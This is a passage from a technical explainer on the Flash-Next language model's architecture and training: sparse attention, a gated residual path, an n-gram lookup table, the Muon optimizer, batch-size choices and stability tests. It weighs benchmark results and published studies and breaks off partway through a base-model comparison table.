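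Switching to sparse attention directly after this step clearly hurt performance, so the team trained the whole model with QSA for another 8,000 steps, on about 200 billion tokens, to let the other weights adapt. The training loss stayed within about 0.0001 of the loss for a version that kept full attention.

The finished models also scored about the same. The table includes two tests of retrieval from long texts. In RULER, the model must find planted information, and in this version of MRCR, it must pick out the right one of eight similar passages.

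| Test | Full attention | QSA |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight general benchmarks | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| RULER, up to 128,000 tokens | 99.84 | 99.89 |
| RULER, 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 90.08 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 128,000 tokens | 97.14 | 95.98 |
| MRCR, 256,000 tokens | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 512,000 tokens | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| MRCR, 1 million tokens | 20.71 | 26.44 |

QSA was ahead on seven of the eight general benchmarks, though mostly by about a point. On MRCR, it was about a point behind at the lengths Flash-Next handles natively, up to 262,144 tokens. Its large leads came beyond that limit, where both versions got most of the questions wrong. QSA probably loses almost no accuracy at normal lengths. It may help at extreme lengths, perhaps because it excludes a lot of irrelevant text, but the model is unreliable there with or without it.

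Some outside evidence suggests the model can work with even less text. *LOCKS* (2026), which proposes a different selection method, reports tests of Flash-Next with QSA limited to between 64 and 512 tokens, instead of its usual 2,048. On AIME26, a mathematics competition, the model scored 86.7% with 512 tokens and 66.7% with 64. On 50 questions from the easier MATH-500, it scored at least 94% at every limit. These tests were small, with one attempt per question, and the results may not carry over to tasks such as finding a clause in a long contract.

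#### What QSA speeds up

A model reads the prompt in a phase called prefill, then writes the answer one token at a time in a phase called decode. At a length of 1 million tokens, the Qwen team measured QSA as 7.6 times as fast as full attention in prefill and 4.9 times as fast in decode. The gains start at around 64,000 tokens.

Based on the model card's dimensions, QSA needs about 80 times fewer operations than full attention for the last token of a million-token text, which alone would suggest a far larger speedup. SemiAnalysis warns that sparse attention in general saves less time than the operation count suggests, because building the index and fetching scattered pieces of memory take time that the count leaves out.

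The 7.6 and 4.9 figures also cover only the attention calculation, which is part of what a user waits for. For the whole model, NVIDIA cites an Alibaba test in which Flash-Next processed prompts 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3.7-Plus, at 1 million tokens and with 90% of the prompt already cached. That speedup reflects both QSA and the smaller model, and the test conditions favour both.

Alibaba's press text, as printed by 紫牛新闻, lists QSA first among the architecture's new features and then says these innovations directly reduced the cost of both training and running the model. That is fair for running the model on long texts, but QSA can explain very little of the reduction in training cost, because Flash-Next's 12 attention layers used full attention for most of training. In a run of 12 trillion tokens, QSA would have been active for less than 2%. If the team had kept full attention to the end,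 Alibaba's calculation would still have given one-ninth.

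## More learned per token: the gated residual and the n-gram table

Flash-Next also trained on about a third as many tokens as Qwen3.7-Plus, and layers that need less compute don't explain how it still scores about as well. Two new components might. The gated residual (GR) changes how layers pass information to each other, and the n-gram table adds 51 billion parameters of stored vectors. Both lower the training loss for a given number of tokens, so a model with them should need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The Qwen team tested them by comparing the quality of models trained on equal numbers of tokens, which doesn't directly measure how many tokens either component saves.

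### The residual path and its bottleneck

The list of 2,560 numbers that represents a token goes through 96 revisions, two in each layer. An ordinary model makes each one by addition:

new x = x + F(x)

Here *x* is the list and *F* is what the step computes from it. This is called a residual connection. Because each step only adds to the list, early information can travel to the top of the stack, and the backward pass has a direct route down to the first layers.

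The drawback is that all 96 steps share one list. Each step normalizes the list, or rescales it to a standard size, before reading it. If every step adds a contribution of the same size in an unrelated direction, the total after 96 steps is about ten times as large as any one contribution. Normalization then shrinks the first step's contribution to about a tenth of its original size. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in which the inputs to neighbouring deep layers become very similar and extra layers then contribute less.

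A longer list could hold more information, but nearly every matrix in the model reads from it or writes to it, so the whole model would need more arithmetic.

### Four branches

The alternative is to keep several lists per token, called branches, and combine them into one list of the usual length before each step, so the attention layers and experts stay the same size. In the simplest version the Qwen team tried, each step reads a weighted sum of four branches and writes its result to one of them, taking the branches in turn. This adds four learned numbers per step and no matrix multiplication. In a 25-billion-parameter test model, this version lowered the loss by about 0.01 after 400 billion tokens.

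Zhu and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had earlier proposed a more flexible scheme. For branches *R*₁ to *R*₄, each step computes

x = a₁R₁ + a₂R₂ + a₃R₃ + a₄R₄

new Rᵢ = (mᵢ₁R₁ + mᵢ₂R₂ + mᵢ₃R₃ + mᵢ₄R₄) + bᵢF(x)

The *a* weights control reading, the *b* weights control writing, and the *m* weights mix the branches with each other. The weights can be static (the same for every token) or dynamic (computed from the token's current branches). In a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, the dynamic version converged 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary path. Taken literally, that figure means the dynamic version would have matched the ordinary model's result after about 280 billion tokens. In a smaller model, eight branches did barely better than four, and a single branch did slightly worse than the ordinary path.

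Mixing becomes risky in large models because its effects multiply from step to step. If each of 96 steps amplified the branches by 10%, the total amplification would be more than 9,000-fold. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports amplification of up to about 3,000-fold in a 27-billion-parameter model with Hyper-Connections, and a jump in the loss at around training step 12,000.

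Their solution, manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC), requires that no mixing weight be negative and that every row and column of the 4-by-4 grid sum to 1, so each new value is a weighted average of the branches. If two branches hold 10 and 2, for example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 turn them into 7.6 and 4.4, which still total 12. The highest amplification fell to about 1.6. The model's final loss was 0.021 lower than with an ordinary residual path, and training took 6.7% longer. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company uses mHC in its V4 models.

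### How the gated residual works

GR keeps the four branches but drops the mixing, and nearly all of its parameters go into reading. For each step, the model does the following:

1. Normalize each branch separately: Nᵢ = norm(Rᵢ).
2. Compute a gate between 0 and 1 for every number in every branch: G = sigmoid(U f(D N)). Here *N* is all four normalized branches joined together, *D* compresses their 10,240 numbers to 320, *f* is a simple non-linear function, and *U* expands the result back to 10,240.
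3. Multiply each number by its gate and average the branches: x = (G₁N₁ + G₂N₂ + G₃N₃ + G₄N₄) / 4.
4. Run the step and add its output to every branch: new Rᵢ = Rᵢ + sᵢF(x). Each *s* is a single number between 0 and 2, also computed from all four branches.

For example, the four normalized branches might hold 2, 0, −1 and 1 at one position in the list. With gates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, the step reads (1.8 + 0 − 0.1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.55. If the step then outputs 0.8 at that position, a branch with a write weight of 1.5 gains 1.2, and one with a write weight of 0.1 gains 0.08.

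Hyper-Connections and mHC multiply a whole branch by one number when they read it. GR reads with a separate weight for every position, so it can take one position mainly from the first branch and the next mainly from the third. The Qwen team also tried using a separate weight for every position when writing, but this gave almost no benefit.

These gates add computation. The matrices *D* and *U* together have 6.6 million weights at each step, which add up to 0.63 billion parameters across the whole model. With the same dimensions, mHC would need only about 24 million in total. GR requires less memory traffic than mHC, because mHC's mixing makes the chip read all four branches one more time per step. Qiu and colleagues don't report how much longer training takes with GR. GR noticeably slows inference. LMSYS made the read step about twice as fast on an NVIDIA B300, and in one test this alone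 raised the whole model's output speed by 7.6%.

The Qwen team tried to reduce the traffic further by reading only the two branches with the highest gates. Pre-training loss and benchmark scores barely changed, but the model was clearly worse after post-training, so the team went back to reading all four. They halved the traffic with almost no loss in quality by storing the branches with one byte per number instead of two.

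### Results for the gated residual

The team compared four versions of the 25-billion-parameter test model, each trained on 560 billion tokens. They averaged each version's scores on the same nine benchmarks used in the attention experiment.

| Residual path | Final loss | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one branch | 1.617 | 50.91 |
| Four branches, static weights | 1.596 | 52.49 |
| Four branches, dynamic mHC | 1.594 | 54.47 |
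| Gated residual | 1.590 | 54.66 |

GR beat the standard path on all nine benchmarks, with the largest gains on MATH and on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. Most of the reduction in loss came from having four branches, which account for 0.021 of the 0.027 even with static weights. The comparison used equal numbers of tokens, but GR required more computation.

Switching from static to dynamic weights lowered the loss by only 0.002 but raised the benchmark average by 1.98 points. Qiu and colleagues conclude that loss alone would have undervalued the change. They may be right, but the team trained each version only once, and the benchmark averages are noisy. When the team tried an n-gram table at seven different depths, for example, the loss varied by only 0.003 while the average moved by up to 1.3 points, with no clear pattern. The gain from dynamic weights is probably real, but its size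 is uncertain.

GR scored higher than dynamic mHC on five benchmarks and lower on four, and Qiu and colleagues call the two comparable at this scale. They prefer GR because it needs less memory traffic and avoids the mixing step, which could cause instability.

DeepSeek's results seem to contradict the decision to drop mixing. When Xie and colleagues added the parts of Hyper-Connections one at a time, mixing accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total reduction in loss. The order of the tests probably explains this. DeepSeek added mixing first, while the model still read all branches equally and wrote the same output to each. Four branches that started out identical would have stayed identical without mixing, so the gain measured for mixing included the benefit of making the branches differ. The Qwen team added mixing last, when the read and write weights already made the branches differ. Other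 researchers are still working on the mixing step, for example in *cmHC* (2026).

Attention Residual, an alternative to GR, may give a lower loss. In it, each step reads a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier steps. In a 28-layer test, the standard path reached a loss of 1.789, while GR and the full version of Attention Residual both reached 1.762. GR has a built-in gate, and with a similar gate, Attention Residual reached 1.758. But Attention Residual has to keep the output of every earlier step, up to 55 lists per token in that model, while GR keeps four.

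To see what the extra branches do, the team traced how much each step's output contributed to the input of every later step in a 20-layer model. The first layer's GDN output supplied 2% of the input to the sixteenth layer's attention step without GR and 13.8% with it, about four times an equal share. One branch carried most of these long-range connections, while the other three mainly linked nearby layers. The team found the same division in all five GR models it examined. This is good evidence that GR eases the bottleneck it was designed for, and the 0.026 drop in loss early in a much larger run suggests that the benefit doesn't disappear with scale.

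### How the n-gram table works

Many short phrases mean something that their separate words don't reveal. An ordinary model works out that meaning over several layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, reproduces an example with "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the model's first layers represented a country, the middle ones represented a royal title, and the sixth was the first to represent the person. An n-gram table lets the model look up a stored vector for such a phrase.

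If each word in "Alexander the Great" is one token, then at "Great" the model looks up the pair "the Great" and the triple "Alexander the Great". A vocabulary of 248,320 tokens allows about 62 billion pairs and 15 quadrillion triples, far too many for each to have its own row in the table. A formula called a hash function therefore converts each sequence into a row number.

A toy version might have a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and a table of 997 rows, with "Alexander" as token 500, "the" as token 7 and "Great" as token 900. The pair "the Great" becomes 7 × 1,000 + 900 = 7,900. Dividing by 997 leaves a remainder of 921, so the model reads row 921. The triple "Alexander the Great" becomes 500,007,900, which leaves a remainder of 436, for row 436. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a hash of this kind in models from the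 Chinese delivery company Meituan. Flash-Next's formula may differ in detail.

Unrelated sequences sometimes land on the same row. In the toy table, token 8 followed by token 897 also goes to row 921. Using several hash functions reduces the harm. In a second table with 991 rows, "the Great" goes to row 963 and the other pair to row 969, so the model can still tell them apart.

Flash-Next uses eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples. According to LMSYS, each lookup returns 160 numbers, and the model joins the 16 results into one vector of 2,560. The table's 51.2 billion parameters are enough for 20 million rows per hash function.

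The retrieved vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so the pair "the Great" returns the same numbers in "Alexander the Great" and "the Great Barrier Reef". At layer 2, after layer 1 has brought in some context, the model therefore compares the vector with each of its four branches and computes one gate per branch. The gate is close to 1 if the vector fits, so that the model adds most of it to that branch, and close to 0 if it doesn't. A short convolution also blends in the gated vectors of a few preceding tokens. In their own 27-billion-parameter model, Cheng and colleagues saw gates open strongly at the end of "Alexander the Great" and of stock phrases such as "By the way".

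The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the computer can calculate them before the model starts on a token. It can then fetch the rows from ordinary memory while layer 1 is running. This wouldn't work for experts, because the router chooses them using the result of the preceding computation. The model fetches only about 5 kilobytes per token. LMSYS moved the table off four NVIDIA H200 chips and freed 23 gibibytes on each, with practically no change in speed.

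Training is more demanding, because the optimizer has to update the rows as well as read them. Cheng and colleagues spread their table across the GPUs during training. At roughly 14 bytes per parameter, as for the experts, Flash-Next's table would need more than 700 gigabytes.

### Adding a table, and making it larger

In the Qwen team's main experiment, an n-gram table with 50 times as many entries as the vocabulary lowered the loss from 1.585 to 1.541 and raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 45.44 to 47.94. The loss fell more than it did with the gated residual, though the two experiments used different training setups. The model with the table also had more parameters in total.

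Placing the table at layer 1, 2 or 25 gave the same loss, and splitting it between two layers gave no consistent benefit. The team chose layer 2 because that leaves time to fetch the rows while layer 1 is running.

The team then varied the size of the n-gram table and replaced the two programming benchmarks with two Chinese knowledge tests, C-Eval and CMMLU. The averages below are calculated from the scores in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, with the Chinese tests shown separately.

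| Table size, relative to vocabulary | Loss | Average of seven other tests | Average of two Chinese tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 45.2 | 67.5 |
| 20 times | 1.553 | 48.0 | 72.0 |
| 50 times | 1.541 | 48.2 | 72.3 |
| 100 times | 1.534 | 47.9 | 73.2 |
| 200 times | 1.526 | 47.4 | 74.1 |

Loss kept falling as the table grew, but the smallest table gave nearly all of the benchmark gain, except on the Chinese tests. A larger table probably helps the model predict additional rare phrases, which lowers the average loss without improving the model's scores on most tests. The released model's table has 20 million entries, about 80 times the size of the vocabulary. On this evidence, a table a quarter of that size might have done about as well on most benchmarks.

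### A table or more experts?

Extra experts also add parameters without adding much arithmetic. To find out which is the better use of parameters, the team removed experts as it enlarged the table, keeping the total constant. Loss was lowest, at 1.197, when the table held 25% of the parameters, compared with 1.202 for experts alone. Benchmark scores did not clearly improve. Averaged over nine tests, the model without a table scored 58.5 and the one with the lowest loss scored 58.2, a difference well within the noise.

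So the Qwen team's results give no reason to think that a model learns more with an n-gram table than with the same number of expert parameters. The table's practical advantage is that its 51 billion parameters can sit in cheap memory, while 51 billion expert parameters would take up space on the accelerators. Training with either would take nearly the same number of FLOPs.

Two other groups got better results from tables. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on 262 billion tokens, each with 26.7 billion parameters and the same number of activated parameters. One had 72 routed experts per layer, and the other had 55 and a 5.7-billion-parameter table. The model with the table had a lower validation loss, 1.622 against 1.634. It also scored higher on every benchmark, with 60.4 against 57.4 on the knowledge test MMLU and 55.9 against 50.9 on the reasoning test BBH.

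Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 68.5-billion-parameter model that had 46% of its parameters in the table. After 1.3 trillion tokens, it beat an expert-only model of equal size on nine of 11 benchmarks and scored 2.3 points higher on average across all 11. They found that tables are worth adding only once a model has many experts, and recommend giving a table at most half of the parameters. Flash-Next meets both conditions, with 512 experts per layer and 29% of its parameters in the table.

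It isn't clear why the Qwen team saw no such benefit. Its test models trained on 300 tokens per activated parameter, compared with about 70 for Cheng and colleagues, and experts may catch up in longer runs. But that doesn't fit the Meituan result, which came after a similar number of tokens per activated parameter to the Qwen team's. Depth may also matter. Liu and colleagues found that a table's advantage shrank in deeper models, and suggest that a vector added at the input fades along the residual path. GR might counteract that fading, but the Qwen team doesn't report testing the table with and without GR.

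The table seems to take over the storage of facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched theirs off after training, the model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. This is a harsh test because the model was trained with the table, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between the two kinds of test is large.

Cheng and colleagues also give one of the few direct measurements of tokens saved. Their model with an n-gram table reached the expert-only model's final loss after 46,000 training steps instead of 50,000, a saving of 8%. Adding a table on top of the existing experts, as Flash-Next does, could save more, but Flash-Next trained on about 67% fewer tokens than Qwen3.7-Plus, a much larger reduction than 8%.

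## Training changes: the Muon optimizer, larger batches and stability

The Qwen team trained Qwen3.5 with AdamW, the standard optimizer. For Flash-Next it switched most of the weights to Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, and then raised the batch size and the learning rate. These changes lower the loss a model reaches on a given number of tokens, so they may help explain why Flash-Next needed only a third of the training text.

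*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that the developers of three other large Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, also used Muon. The optimizer therefore gives Alibaba no special advantage over its competitors.

### What an optimizer does

After each batch of text, the backward pass produces a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Training is slow if the learning rate is too low, but if it is too high, the weights overshoot and the loss can jump.

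One batch gives only a noisy estimate of which direction to adjust the weights, and some weights have much larger gradients than others. AdamW deals with both problems by keeping running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so it adjusts weights with large and small gradients by similar amounts. AdamW treats every weight separately, although most weights belong to matrices that work as a unit.

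### Muon step by step

Muon updates a whole matrix at once. For a weight matrix *W* with gradient *G*, each update goes as follows:

1. Add the gradient to a decaying sum of earlier gradients, called the momentum: new M = 0.95M + G.
2. Look slightly ahead by counting the latest gradient again: N = G + 0.95M.
3. Orthogonalize *N*, which makes all its directions equally strong. Call the result *O*.
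4. Rescale it: U = 0.2 × √(longer side of the matrix) × O.
5. Update the weights: new W = W − η(U + λW). Here η is the learning rate, and λ is a small number that shrinks the weights a little each time, which is called weight decay.

The third step, orthogonalization, distinguishes Muon. Suppose *N* is a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It combines a change of strength 9, which raises all four entries together, with a change of strength 1, which raises the diagonal entries and lowers the other two. Orthogonalization sets both strengths to 1, which leaves a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the gradients were steady, AdamW would turn all four entries into 1, and the weaker change would disappear.

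Muon can therefore learn from patterns that one dominant direction would otherwise drown out. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this at Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. They trained two copies of a 16-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens, one with each optimizer. In more than 90% of the weight matrices, Muon spread the strength more evenly across directions.

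#### Eight rounds of Newton–Schulz

Computing the strengths exactly is slow on a GPU, so Muon approximates the result with matrix multiplications, in a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. It first divides the matrix by its overall size, so that no strength is above 1. Each round then changes every strength *s* to

as + bs³ + cs⁵

In Jordan's original version, *a* is 3.4445, *b* is −4.7750 and *c* is 2.0315. The strengths in the example start at 0.99 and 0.11. After one round they are 0.71 and 0.37, and after five they are 0.70 and 0.75. They don't settle at exactly 1, but they end up nearly equal, although one started nine times as large as the other.

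The Qwen team uses eight rounds, with coefficients that change from round to round to make the result more accurate. The Moonshot researchers had found that ten rounds gave a more accurate result than five but no better model. The Qwen team used more than five for stability, because the extra accuracy made sudden jumps in the gradient smaller and rarer in its stress tests. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a version with ten rounds in two stages.

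The rescaling in step 4 corrects for the shape of the matrix. In an orthogonalized matrix, the typical entry shrinks as the longer side grows. One of Flash-Next's expert matrices measures 2,560 by 640, so its typical entry would be about 0.02, and multiplying by 0.2 × √2,560 brings it to 0.2. AdamW's updates are typically 0.2 to 0.4 before the learning rate is applied, so the two optimizers can share one learning rate.

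#### Which weights use Muon

| Muon | AdamW or Adam |
|---|---|
| Expert matrices | Router |
| Attention's query, key, value and output matrices | Input embeddings and output layer |
| Main input and output matrices of Gated DeltaNet | Output gates, and Gated DeltaNet's decay and write-strength projections |
| Key and value matrices of the n-gram layer | The n-gram table itself |
| | The gated residual's two large projections |

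The experts contain about 97% of the main network's parameters, so Muon trains nearly all of it. The router is a matrix too, but each row scores a different expert, and the team suspects the rows have too little in common for orthogonalization to help. Muon made the router unstable early in training and brought no clear benefit later, so the team used AdamW for it. *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also trains its routers with AdamW for this reason. The gated residual's projections did better with AdamW as well, perhaps because they are very long and narrow.

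Training software often stores several matrices as one block. Orthogonalizing the whole block would mix unrelated directions, so the Qwen team splits it first. Splitting the attention and Gated DeltaNet blocks into separate heads improved loss and benchmark scores.

### How much computation Muon saves

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives no figure for how much Muon saves over AdamW, but several other groups have measured it. Besides the Moonshot study, there are results from the company Essential AI (*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, 2025), Stanford (Wen, Hall and colleagues, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2025) and New York University (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, 2025). *LoopTitan* (2026) has results for a small mixture-of-experts model.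 The table's last column shows how much more training AdamW needed to reach the same loss.

| Study | Model size | AdamW's training relative to Muon's |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (Moonshot) | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | 1.9 times |
| Qiu and colleagues (New York University) | 0.2 to 1.4 billion | 1.4 times |
| *LoopTitan* | Small mixture of experts | 1.5 times in short runs, 1.4 in longer ones |
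| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | 0.1 to 4 billion | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Wen and colleagues (Stanford) | 0.1 to 1.2 billion | 1.3 times, falling to 1.1 in the largest model |

A small replication, *Muon* (2025), also found that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. But the higher estimates of Muon's advantage may partly reflect poorly tuned AdamW runs. Wen and colleagues made AdamW twice as fast in one widely used setup just by choosing a better learning rate. The Moonshot researchers searched for good AdamW settings, but trained each model for a fairly short time relative to its size.

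Small differences in loss can also change these multiples a lot, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. The New York University team points out that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation. Muon's advantage held steady from their smallest to their largest models when they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay correctly for model size, but quickly disappeared when they didn't. They suspect that such settings explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies.

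Moonshot's own curves suggest that the saving shrinks in larger runs. The fitted loss is 2.506 × C^−0.052 for Muon and 2.608 × C^−0.054 for AdamW, where *C* is computation. AdamW's loss falls slightly faster as computation increases, so the gap narrows. If *C* is in petaflop/s-days (a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), as the size of the losses implies, AdamW would need only about 1.5 times as much computation to match a Muon run of 4.3 × 10²³ operations, the estimate for training Flash-Next on 12 trillion tokens. This is a long extrapolation from rounded exponents. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) also criticises such fits for merging model size and training length into one quantity.

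*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) has the training runs closest in size to Flash-Next's. It compares the optimizers on a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them activated, trained on 3 trillion tokens, and on a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both. The runs used up to about 5 × 10²² operations, roughly a ninth of the estimate for Flash-Next. The results make it unlikely that Muon's benefit disappears in large models, but they don't show how many tokens Muon saves.

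A multiple between 1.1 and 1.5 seems most likely for a model like Flash-Next, though the Moonshot result suggests that 2 is possible. The likely range means 9% to 33% fewer tokens, well short of the 67% drop in Flash-Next's token count.

#### The cost of Muon itself

Muon's extra arithmetic adds under 1% to the total arithmetic of training, and larger batches make that share smaller. Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running average per weight instead of two. For Flash-Next's experts, this saves about 480 gigabytes if each number takes four bytes.

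The time Muon takes depends heavily on the software. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on one GPU with an unoptimized version of Muon. The optimizer took 56–70% of the training time, compared with 6–9% for AdamW. Muon did better with equal data, but AdamW reached a lower loss on language in equal time. Akhtar and colleagues caution that this ranking may not hold for large models, where Moonshot reports that the optimizer usually takes only 1–3% of the time.

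Developers usually split each matrix in a large model across many chips, but Newton–Schulz needs the whole matrix. *Dion* (2025) estimates that repeating the same orthogonalization on many chips could become a bottleneck for a 405-billion-parameter model. The Qwen team instead assigns each whole matrix to one chip and uses estimates of the work to balance the load across chips. It also launches the many small calculations in an update as one prepared sequence, which avoids a delay before each one. These measures reduce GPU-hours but not FLOPs.

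### Larger batches and a higher learning rate

The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes between updates. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in each update and lets more chips work at once. However, the model then gets fewer updates from the same amount of text, and beyond a certain batch size the reduction in noise no longer makes up for the lost updates.

Muon seems to tolerate large batches better than AdamW. Essential AI trained 500-million-parameter models with batches from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, and 1-billion-parameter models across a range of batch sizes. Muon needed fewer tokens than AdamW, and the difference stayed the same or grew as the batch got larger. One plausible reason is that orthogonalization strengthens weak directions whether they contain useful information or noise, and a larger batch contains less noise. Large batches also suit sparse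 models, because each expert processes only part of the batch. In Flash-Next, the router sends each expert an average of only about 160,000 of the 8.4 million tokens in a batch.

The Qwen team chooses the batch size and learning rate with a formula fitted to many small training runs. After changing the architecture and the optimizer, the team refitted the formula, which gave a larger batch size and a higher learning rate.

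The team first tested the new batch size on a model with 10.8 billion parameters, 0.89 billion of them activated, trained on 4 trillion tokens.

| Tokens per batch | Approximate number of updates | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6 million (old recipe) | 317,000 | 1.5774 |
| 25.2 million (new recommendation) | 159,000 | 1.5702 |
| 37.7 million | 106,000 | 1.5707 |

The new setting lowered the loss by 0.0072 with half as many updates. That reduction is equivalent to roughly 9% of the training computation, according to the New York University team's rule of thumb. The learning rate changed along with the batch size, so the larger batch may not be the only cause of the improvement.

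The second test used a model slightly larger than Flash-Next, with 156 billion parameters, 7 billion of them activated. The team trained it on 419 billion tokens with five settings and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks.

| Setting | Tokens per batch | Learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 recipe | 4.2 million | 0.00068 | 56.41 |
| New recommendation | 8.4 million | 0.00176 | 60.55 |
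| Lower learning rate | 8.4 million | 0.00124 | 59.14 |
| Higher learning rate | 8.4 million | 0.00249 | 60.10 |
| Larger batch | 10.5 million | 0.00201 | 60.06 |

The new recommendation beat the Qwen3.5 recipe on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 4.1 points, and its final loss was 0.0078 lower. The four newer settings had almost the same loss, but their average scores differed by up to 1.4 points. Differences of about a point may therefore be noise, but the 4.1-point gain is clearly larger.

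The team had chosen the Qwen3.5 recipe for a different architecture and optimizer, so the four-point gain measures what they would have lost by keeping the old settings after changing both. Qwen3.5 itself might not have gained four points from the new settings, and adding these points to the gains from Muon or the gated residual could count the same improvement twice.

#### Dropping batch-size warmup

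Developers of large models often start with small batches and enlarge them during early training, a practice called batch-size warmup. Small batches are enough at first because almost any text would change the weights in roughly the same useful direction. Later improvements are subtler, so more text is needed per update to separate them from noise.

The Qwen team tested a batch-size warmup on the 10.8-billion-parameter model. The batch started at 6.3 million tokens and grew in equal steps to 25.2 million, which it reached after 524 billion tokens of training. That phase took about 51,000 updates instead of 21,000, so the whole run needed 18.8% more updates. The final loss was 0.00025 higher than without the warmup, and 0.00035 higher in a second version with a lower peak learning rate, but both differences are within the noise.

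The team therefore trained Flash-Next with full-sized batches from the start. This shortens the run but leaves the FLOPs per token unchanged, so it doesn't contribute to the one-ninth figure. The time saved is probably less than the 18.8% suggests, since a smaller batch also takes less time to process. Other developers still use a warmup with Muon, including for the large runs in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*.

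### Stability

During a long training run, the loss sometimes jumps. A small spike may fade within a few steps, but after a serious one the developers may have to go back to a saved copy of the model and repeat part of the run. If a company rents 1,000 processors at $2 an hour each and has to go back 12 hours, it loses $24,000 of computation, plus the rent while engineers look for the cause. An operation count based on the final model's training tokens leaves out this wasted work.

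Fear of spikes also makes developers choose cautious learning rates, so a more stable model can learn faster even if no spike ever occurs.

#### The stress tests

To provoke instability with little compute, the Qwen team trained a 25-billion-parameter model at several times its best learning rate and never lowered the rate, though a normal run would. It counted a spike whenever the loss rose more than 0.1 above its recent median.

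| Learning rate | Setup | Spikes per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the best | Qwen3.5 design, AdamW | 4.3 |
| 2 times the best | Muon, with or without the gated residual | 0.2 |
| 3 times the best | AdamW, no gate | 32.0 |
| 3 times the best | AdamW, with the gate | 3.2 |
| 4 times the best | Qwen3.5 design, AdamW | 183 |
| 4 times the best | Muon and the gated residual | 0 |

The team also tested the gate alone, the part of the gated residual that scales what each step reads, at three times the best learning rate. Adding it to an ordinary model with a single residual path cut spikes by 90%. According to the team, a network without a gate has to control the size of its signals in a riskier way, by producing a few extremely large values so that the others shrink when normalization divides everything by the overall size. A gate can shrink them directly. With the gate, the largest values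 at three times the best learning rate were smaller than those of the ungated model at the normal rate.

Muon also helped on its own. At four times the best learning rate, neither Muon run reached the threshold for gradient clipping, a safeguard that scales down unusually large gradients. The AdamW run crossed it on 213 of 19,932 steps, or about 1%, though the Qwen team describes this as engaging the safeguard "continuously". It is unclear whether each optimizer ran at a multiple of its own best rate. If they all ran at the same rate, the test was easier for Muon, which seems to work best at higher rates.

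Training with Muon can still be unstable. *EnergyCal* (2026) reports severe loss spikes in sparse models trained with a variant called MuonH, though ordinary Muon with weight decay did better. The Qwen team saw a milder version of the problem when it compared the first 276 billion tokens of Flash-Next's training with two Muon-trained runs of the Qwen3.5 design. Typical gradients were about twice as large in the run without a gated residual as in the other two, and only that run crossed the clipping threshold.

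#### The full training run

The team reports that Flash-Next finished training without any loss spikes or unusual jumps in the gradient. It didn't need the extra limits that some developers place on attention scores or expert outputs. This is good evidence that the recipe works at full scale, and it suggests the team lost little or no computation to spikes.

How much money this saved compared with Qwen3.7-Plus is unknown. The Qwen team says it successfully scaled the Qwen3.5 design with AdamW, but does not say how many spikes or restarts that run had. If there were few, the main benefit of the added stability was the higher learning rate.

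## Whether the cheaper model is as good, and what explains the saving

A lower training cost is only impressive if the cheaper model is about as good. Alibaba compared Flash-Next with Qwen3.7-Plus first as base models and then after post-training. The base-model comparison is the better test of the one-ninth figure, because the claimed saving is in pre-training, and post-training can raise a model's scores independently.

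### The base models

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives scores on 14 tests. On most of them, the prompt includes a few solved examples, because a base model only continues text and needs a pattern to follow.

| Test | Flash-Next | Qwen3.7-Plus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 89.33 | 85.42 | +3.91 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 51.36 | 48.42 | +2.94 |
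| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, harder version) | 73.23 | 70.90 | +2.33 |
| SWEBench-Pretrain (software fixes) | 50.99 | 49.24 | +1.75 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 90.87 | 89.41 | +1.46 |
| EvalPlus (programming in Python) | 78.76 | 78.06 | +0.70 |
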